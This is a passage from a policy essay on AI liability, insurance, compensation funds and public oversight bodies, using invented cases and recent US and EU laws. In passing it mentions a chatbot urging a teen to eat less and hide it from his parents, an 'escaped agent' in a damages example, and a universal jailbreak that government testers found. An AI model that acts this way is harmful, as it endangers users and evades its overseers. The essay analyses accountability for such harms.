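cost of the precaution ≤ fall in the chance of an accident × what the company would actually pay.

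Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk each year of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. A precaution costing $300 million a year would halve the risk. Society would gain 0.5% of $100 billion, or $500 million, so the precaution is worth taking. But the company can't lose more than $10 billion, so its own expected saving is only $50 million, and it does better to skip the precaution.

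A negligence rule is sometimes better than strict liability in this situation. If the precaution cost $80 million, the company would still skip it under strict liability, because it would save only $50 million. Under a negligence rule, a careful company pays nothing even if an accident happens, so taking the precaution would remove its whole expected liability of $100 million (1% of $10 billion) and be worth the $80 million. This works only if a court can tell afterwards what proper care would have been, which may be very difficult for a new kind of AI system.

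The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a small harm that could have been a disaster, courts should add punitive damages for the risk the company took. If an escaped agent did $2 million of damage but had a one in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, the added sum might be around $100 million. Companies would have a reason to be careful because they would pay for some of the risk before a catastrophe, while they still could. But experts would disagree widely about the odds of the larger disaster. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, and this award would be 50 times. The proposal also wouldn't help with a disaster that came without a smaller accident first.

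Liability also fails when victims can't trace the harm. Suppose a biased lending tool costs 10,000 people $1,000 each. If only 1% of them find out and win in court, the lender pays $100,000 for $10 million of damage. If testing the tool for bias would cost $1 million, the lender saves money by not testing. Courts would have to award each winner 100 times their loss to make up for the claims that nobody brought. Using audits to detect more of the harm is more realistic, and fairer to the other 9,900 victims.

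Sometimes there is nobody to sue, because a start-up has closed or an anonymous programmer has modified a free model and disappeared. Europe's product rules don't apply to open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and a claim generally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

### Insurance and compensation funds

Governments could require developers to carry insurance, as most countries require of drivers. In 2017 the European Parliament called for compulsory insurance and compensation mechanisms for robots, according to CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*. If the developer in the example had to insure the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be about $1 billion a year, or $500 million with the precaution. The company would then save $500 million in premiums by spending $300 million on the precaution.

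That result depends on the insurer being able to check whether the company takes the precaution. If it can't, it has to charge every company the same, and an insured company may become less careful because somebody else pays. Insurers would therefore need much of the access that independent auditors need. They also lack a long record of AI accidents like the one they use to price car insurance, and some have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

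Insurers would also be unlikely to cover $100 billion. The American nuclear industry's shared pool is around $15 billion. If the developer had that much cover on top of its own $10 billion, halving the risk would reduce the expected payout by $125 million, still less than the $300 million that the precaution would cost. Compulsory insurance would work much better for pharmacy chatbots and delivery robots, whose accidents are small enough to insure and frequent enough for insurers to price.

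A compensation fund can pay people even when no solvent company is responsible. The EU's product liability rules allow countries to set up such funds for victims who can't get compensation from anyone else, preferably without using public money. The United States has run a fund for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine protects against. An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. If a person's injury fits the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

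A similar fund could help people injured by chatbots or medical software, if experts could agree on such a table. A fund for hiring software would be harder to design, because an unfair rejection looks the same as a fair one until someone examines the records. A flat levy would also charge careful and careless developers the same amount per customer. To give companies a reason to prevent harm, the levy would have to rise with each developer's record of claims.

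## The case for a public body that can audit, hear complaints and order redress

A compensation fund can pay an injured person, but it can't inspect a company, correct a wrong decision or make anyone repair a faulty system. Auditors, ombudsmen and courts each do part of that work. The argument for having one public body, or several together, do all of it has five premises.

1. An AI company's interests sometimes diverge from those of the people its systems affect.
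2. Nobody can rely on a body that the company controls to correct this.
3. Audits can prevent harm but don't repair it.
4. Courts repair too few harms, and repair them too late.
5. A public body would do better, at an acceptable cost.

If all five are true, a body founded in law should inspect companies, decide complaints and order remedies.

### Testing the premises

A company's interests diverge from those of the people it harms more in some cases than in others. It has its own reasons to fix a chatbot that injures a customer's child, but it loses very little when its face recognition software misdirects police to a stranger. The premise is only that these interests sometimes diverge, which is hard to dispute.

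Company-controlled bodies can correct mistakes that are cheap to fix, as Meta's Oversight Board shows, but they are unreliable when a correction would be expensive or when they depend on the company to learn that something went wrong. Hadfield and Andrew Freedman point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that the public knows about AI developers' hacking failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman has a stake in the question because he runs Fathom, which has hoped to certify AI systems itself, but the point is correct. Steele (2026) reaches a similar view from the history of finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*. He thinks self-regulatory organisations in finance have a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

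Audits don't repair harm, almost by definition, though they can make repair easier. An auditor who finds that a filter wrongly removed thousands of posts may also have the list of posts to restore, but somebody still has to order the company to restore them.

The premise about courts is harder to establish, because nobody has counted the people AI systems harm or knows what share of them get a remedy in court. Derek Mobley has waited since 2023 for a finding on Workday's hiring software, but suits by families and states have put real pressure on chatbot companies. Courts do worst with claims worth a few thousand dollars, which is probably what most unfair decisions about jobs, loans and benefits are worth. For deaths and serious injuries, courts are still the best option, and a new body shouldn't take away the right to sue.

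The weakest premise in the case for a public body is that it would do better than companies policing themselves. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is good evidence that one can. But New York City's consumer agency missed most of the possible violations that state auditors later found at the same companies, and in the Dutch childcare scandal a public authority caused the harm itself. These public institutions differed in what they could find out, what they could order, and whether anyone checked their work.

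### Powers and safeguards

The table lists eight features that a public body would need, with an existing institution that shows why each one matters.

| Feature | What it would allow or require | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and information | Inspectors can visit a company, demand its records, question staff and test its systems | Platforms withheld the disputed content in 72% of the Appeals Centre Europe's decisions |
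| Own-initiative inquiries | The body can investigate before anyone complains | New York City's agency waited for complaints about hiring tools and got very few |
| Binding orders | Companies must pay, correct a decision or change a practice | The Dutch National Ombudsman recommended compensation in 2017, and the first families got it at the end of 2019 |
| Group remedies | One finding covers everyone in the same position | Dutch parents appealed one at a time, and most lost |
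| Secure funding | A levy that the law fixes for several years | Meta can stop funding its Oversight Board after 2028 |
| Fixed terms | Members keep their seats unless they misbehave | Three OpenAI directors lost theirs after dismissing Sam Altman |
| Published reasons | Outsiders can judge the decisions and learn from them | Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its safety committee has ever blocked a release |
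| Appeal to a court | A judge can correct the body's mistakes | FINRA can't safely expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision |

A statutory right of entry would be a large change for frontier developers. Nguyen and colleagues note that outside evaluators now get access at each company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. More than 100 AI experts and evaluators have signed an open letter asking for better terms, including access equal to that of senior employees, full control over what they write and protection from retaliation. Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026) quotes the letter's description of these outside evaluations as "a complement to, rather than a replacement for" other outside oversight.

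According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), Anthropic itself proposed a legal framework in June that would require developers to show an independent evaluator their unredacted risk reports and their most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review, including a view on whether the developer's redactions were justified. The developer could protect confidential information but generally couldn't stop the evaluator from publishing concerns.

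Group remedies would do the most to increase the number of people helped. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2,000 applicants, 1% of them complain, and the body upholds 18 of those 20 complaints. Only 18 people get a remedy. If the body can instead order the company to find everyone the fault affected and give them a remedy, and the company has records for 90% of them, 1,800 people get one.

A large redress order needs a right of appeal, but a company with good lawyers could use appeals to delay every payment. The body could therefore require companies to pay small individual awards at once, and suspend only large group orders while a court hears the appeal. Complainants should be free to reject the body's decision and sue, as customers of British banks can.

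Most of these safeguards match the tests of independence that company-created boards struggled to pass. But those tests concern independence from companies, and police forces, tax authorities and benefits offices use AI too. A public body with authority only over companies could do nothing about the Fargo police or the Dutch tax authority. It therefore also needs authority over public agencies that use AI, and it can't report to a minister whose department it may have to investigate.

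### Four designs and two cases

Governments could give these powers to existing regulators, to a new agency, to licensed private auditors under public supervision, or to an ombudsman. Two invented cases help to compare these options.

Nadia, an accountant, applies for a job at an insurance company. Its screening software rejects her within an hour because it treats the two years she spent recovering from cancer as a sign of unreliability. She gets an email rejecting her without explaining why. A small firm sells the same software to 300 employers.

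Tom is 14. Over several months a chatbot encouraged him to eat less and to hide this from his parents. He spent five weeks in hospital, which cost his family $60,000. The developer's systems had flagged dozens of his conversations, but nobody acted.

**Wider powers for existing regulators.** Nadia would go to the employment regulator, which already knows discrimination law and would recognise that the tool may be penalising a disability. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission investigates complaints like hers, but it has to sue if a private employer refuses to settle. With wider powers, it could inspect the software firm and order all 300 employers to reconsider the people they wrongly rejected. Tom's family would go to a consumer regulator, which could demand the developer's logs and order changes to the chatbot, but would need a new power to award the family money.

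Giving these powers to existing regulators is the quickest design to set up, since the offices and staff are already there. But each regulator would have to find its own AI specialists, and some harms would go unaddressed because two regulators each thought the other was responsible.

**A new AI agency** could cover both cases, and its specialists could test the hiring tool before Nadia applied. It would also see when the same underlying model caused trouble in hiring and in chatbots. However, it would take years to build, and it would have to learn employment law, medicine and banking from scratch. If it also tested whether frontier models could help with biological weapons, it would probably take a long time to get to Nadia's complaint.

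Under one form of co-regulation, a public office licenses **private auditors** and the law requires companies to use them. An auditor who compared applicants with and without a gap for illness would find the fault in Nadia's case, and the software firm could fix it before she applied. The auditor would miss the fault if they tested only for differences by race and sex, which is all New York City's law requires. In Tom's case, an auditor might discover that the chatbot's safeguards weaken over long conversations. But an auditor cannot help either of them once the harm has happened, and the developer could even show Tom's family a clean audit as evidence that it had been careful.

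**An AI ombudsman.** Nadia could complain for free. An investigator would obtain her score and the reasons for it, and an ombudsman could order the insurer to reconsider her application or, if it had filled the job, to compensate her. Tom's family could also get an investigator to read the logs without a lawsuit. An award of $60,000 plus compensation for distress would be well within the Financial Ombudsman Service's limit. But if the developer denied that the chatbot caused Tom's illness, the case would depend on medical evidence that a court is better at testing.

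An ombudsman who only answers complaints would leave the tool running at the other 299 employers. And Nadia can't complain unless somebody tells her that software rejected her.

| Design | Nadia | Tom's family | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators | A ruling, and an order covering all 300 employers | An inquiry, and money if the law adds that power | Scattered expertise, gaps between regulators |
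| New agency | Might find the fault before she applies | An inquiry with expert staff | Years to build, and small cases may come last |
| Licensed auditors | Prevention, if the auditor tests for the right thing | Prevention only | No remedy afterwards |
| Ombudsman | A free ruling within months | A free ruling, or evidence for a lawsuit | Sees only the people who complain |

No single design handles both cases well. The best arrangement probably combines an ombudsman for individual complaints, existing regulators for orders that cover a whole group, and auditors whom a public office assigns and re-checks. A new agency makes most sense for testing frontier models, which no existing regulator was set up to do. This would be less tidy than a single body, but British finance already separates complaints from industry-wide orders. Nadia and Tom's parents would still need one place to send a complaint,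 so they didn't have to work out which office was responsible.

### What current laws provide

The leading American laws on frontier AI would help neither of them. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty for a breach. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, and harm to one boy is far below that threshold. The definition of an incident also includes a loss of control over a model that injures someone, but Tom's chatbot was probably working much as its maker intended. The screening tool is unlikely to count as a frontier model.

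An earlier draft of SB 53 required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators dropped the requirement. The final act protects employees who report dangers, and a worker who successfully sues over a breach of those protections can recover legal fees. The act therefore gives a company's staff stronger rights than it gives the people harmed by the company's models.

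New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought the act closer to California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office within that department and requires large developers to fund it. These developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

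New York's office has the secure funding that many oversight bodies lack, and its power to write rules could become important. But the act gives it no explicit right to enter a company or test a model. Nobody can sue under the act itself over a violation, although existing rights to sue remain. In both states, a member of the public can report an incident, and the office may review the report but doesn't have to answer it. Both states also exempt companies' incident reports from public-records requests, so a harmed person can't use such a request to get a report that might help their case.

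Illinois went further on auditing in July 2026, when its governor signed a law requiring major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

The strongest inspector is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, order a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, which is 200 times New York's highest penalty for a single violation.

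Even so, the AI Office can't compensate anyone. Under the act, companies that build products on a model have a formal right to complain to the office about the model's developer, but the people those products harm do not.

| | Checks companies | Can penalise them | Rules on a person's complaint | Orders compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Through their own reports | Up to $1 million per violation | No | No |
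| RAISE Act | Through their own reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, and can test models | Up to 3% of worldwide sales | No | No |

Legislators wrote these laws mainly to prevent catastrophes, so they haven't failed just because they don't help Nadia. But politicians overstate what the laws do when they cite them as proof that the law now protects people from AI. Other laws come closer to helping her. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes SB 947, which California's legislature passed in 2026 to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. That ban doesn't help Nadia because it covers people who already have a job, and she was never hired.

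### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Companies might accept more inspection if they got something in return. The first version of California's SB 813 proposed such a bargain. It would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a defence against any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

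The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes how a bill would have limited lawsuits over certified AI systems. A company could have noticed serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system, put the cars on the road anyway and owed nothing to the family of a pedestrian they killed. Families also couldn't have sued over a certified chatbot that encouraged users to kill themselves. The committee expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards, and each certifier would have audited its own independence. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify as certifiers and that it was one of them.

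Supporters, including academics, argued that independent experts, unlike a legislature, could keep standards up to date as the technology changed. That is a good argument for certification, but it doesn't justify leaving injured people worse off. California's trial lawyers, who have a financial interest in lawsuits, replied correctly that courts can already take a company's compliance with good standards into account.

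The senator behind the bill agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken proper care. This was a much smaller concession to companies, because anyone suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. But a family would probably have needed another expert witness to explain why the certifier was wrong.

The earlier example of a lawyer who works for a third of the winnings gives a rough idea of the cost to claimants. The smallest claim worth taking is

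cost of the case ÷ (lawyer's share × chance of winning).

If a case costs $60,000 to bring and has an even chance of winning, the smallest claim worth bringing is $360,000. If a certificate raised the costs to $80,000 and cut the chance of winning to 40%, that minimum would rise to $600,000. If the family had to prove intentional misconduct and had a 2% chance of succeeding, it would be $9 million. These numbers are invented, but full immunity would have shut out almost everyone, while the presumption would have shut out people with medium-sized claims.

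The bill, as it stood in July 2026, would have created a seven-member public commission, with two seats for AI businesses and others for an academic, a workers' representative and a civil society representative. The commission would have written safety standards for auditors to apply. Amendments on 24 August removed both the commission and the state standards, a change that BSA, a software industry association, welcomed in a letter to the legislature.

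Governor Newsom signed what remained of SB 813 on 9 September. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Companies don't have to hire one, and those that do can pay it directly as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits the law covers.

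In a lawsuit, an audit under the new law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Claimants therefore lose very little, and an audit that found problems could help them. But the wording applies to any audit that was performed, whether or not the system passed. A company might try to impress a jury with an audit that went badly, so the claimant's lawyer will need to obtain the full report.

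Limiting the right to sue can be reasonable if injured people have another way to get compensation. American vaccine makers have substantial protection from lawsuits, but people with vaccine injuries can claim from a compensation fund. The first version of SB 813 would have taken away the right to sue and offered injured people nothing in its place. A fairer arrangement for AI would protect certified companies from punitive damages or state penalties, but not from claims for compensation.

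### Who would control the body?

Just after President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that a US AI regulator would answer to the White House. According to Gadinis, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has done so since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. A president could dismiss the regulator's head for ruling against a friendly company, or press the regulator to go after a hostile one, and fixed terms would offer little protection.

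Gadinis would instead copy the international system for setting accounting standards. The accounting profession founded an international committee in 1973, which he says was a club for its first quarter-century. In 2001 it became a board independent of the industry. Its members work full-time and draw their salaries from a foundation they don't control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. A similar board could write standards for frontier AI developers, and auditors would check whether each developer met them.

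This would be a clear improvement on what the industry has planned for SAFA. But it still relies on public power, because by Gadinis's own account the club reformed only after the SEC refused to recognise its rules. Written standards and auditors, both of which Enron had, also aren't enough without somebody to supervise the auditors. And a standards board wouldn't give Nadia or Tom's parents the ruling they need on what happened to them.

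His objection counts heavily against putting all these powers in one American federal agency. It counts much less against state bodies, since a president can't dismiss New York's superintendent of financial services, though Congress could override the state's law. Fixed terms still work in countries where the head of government can't remove a regulator at will. A right of appeal to the courts limits what any politically controlled body could do to a company. It does less for a complainant whose case the body quietly drops, which is another reason to let people sue instead.

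Companies can also gain influence over a regulator without a president's help. They meet its staff constantly, know more than it does and can offer its best people better jobs. SB 813's public commission was removed before it could be set up. The industry had opposed the bill throughout, although BSA's approval doesn't prove that lobbying caused the removal. A levy fixed in law helps because companies can't withhold it.

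Hearing complaints should help as well. An agency that deals only with developers may come to see every problem as they do. Having to answer thousands of harmed people too, with published reasons, will make it harder to ignore a pattern that embarrasses the industry. Nguyen and colleagues think the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and left out people's worries about jobs and privacy.

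### Expertise, speed and small firms

Few specialists can examine a frontier model, which limits how much a public body can inspect, but governments have recruited some of them. Gadinis mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release and found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Most complaints would take much less skill to investigate. An investigator looking into what went wrong for Nadia would need her file, the tool's settings and perhaps an afternoon of test applications.

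A more serious worry is that a public body would be too slow. California has given itself until 2028 to write criteria for evaluators and until 2029 to register auditors. Today's models will be long out of date by then. A public body will never write technical rules as fast as companies change their products, but it can still decide cases quickly if, like Britain's Financial Ombudsman, it judges what was fair instead of whether the company broke a detailed rule. To deal with urgent dangers, it would need the power to suspend a feature for a few weeks while it investigates, with a quick hearing before a judge.

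Small firms would find the cost hardest to bear. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual sales. That threshold makes sense for inspecting frontier models but would be a bad rule for complaints, because the small firm behind Nadia's screening tool affects applicants at 300 employers. To keep fees low for small firms, the body can instead charge nothing for the first few complaints against a firm each year, as the Financial Ombudsman does.

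The software industry's worry about conflicting state rules is also fair. A company that sells in 50 states doesn't want 50 different audits. SB 813 requires the state agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for similar rules elsewhere, and other states could do the same.

### Global companies and national bodies

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that they also want outside experts to have enough access to judge the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and call countries together when AI passed agreed thresholds. Germany and Canada signed, but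 the United States and China, where most leading developers are based, did not. Nor did the UK, France, Japan or India.

An international inspectorate without the United States and China would have no right to enter most of the important AI laboratories. Britain hopes to bring more countries in by using its G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate what its prime minister, Andy Burnham, calls the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Because the G20 includes the United States and China, the plan is more ambitious than the September statement and harder to agree on.

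Stan Karanasios, a professor at the University of Queensland, suggests the international agencies for aviation and nuclear energy as models, according to Human Resources Director. Both show that rival governments can accept common standards and outside checks. But the aviation agency audits governments, not airlines, and it can't ground a plane. Neither agency rules on claims from injured people. Even a successful international body for AI would probably deal with catastrophic risks and leave individual complaints to each country.

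National bodies are better placed to handle those complaints. Tom's country can require the developer to join an ombudsman scheme as a condition of selling its chatbot there, as Britain does with banks, and can fine a company that ignores a ruling. This works well for a large market such as the EU, but a small country has less leverage because a developer might leave rather than comply. Small countries could gain leverage by agreeing to enforce one another's rulings, as EU members already do with court judgments.
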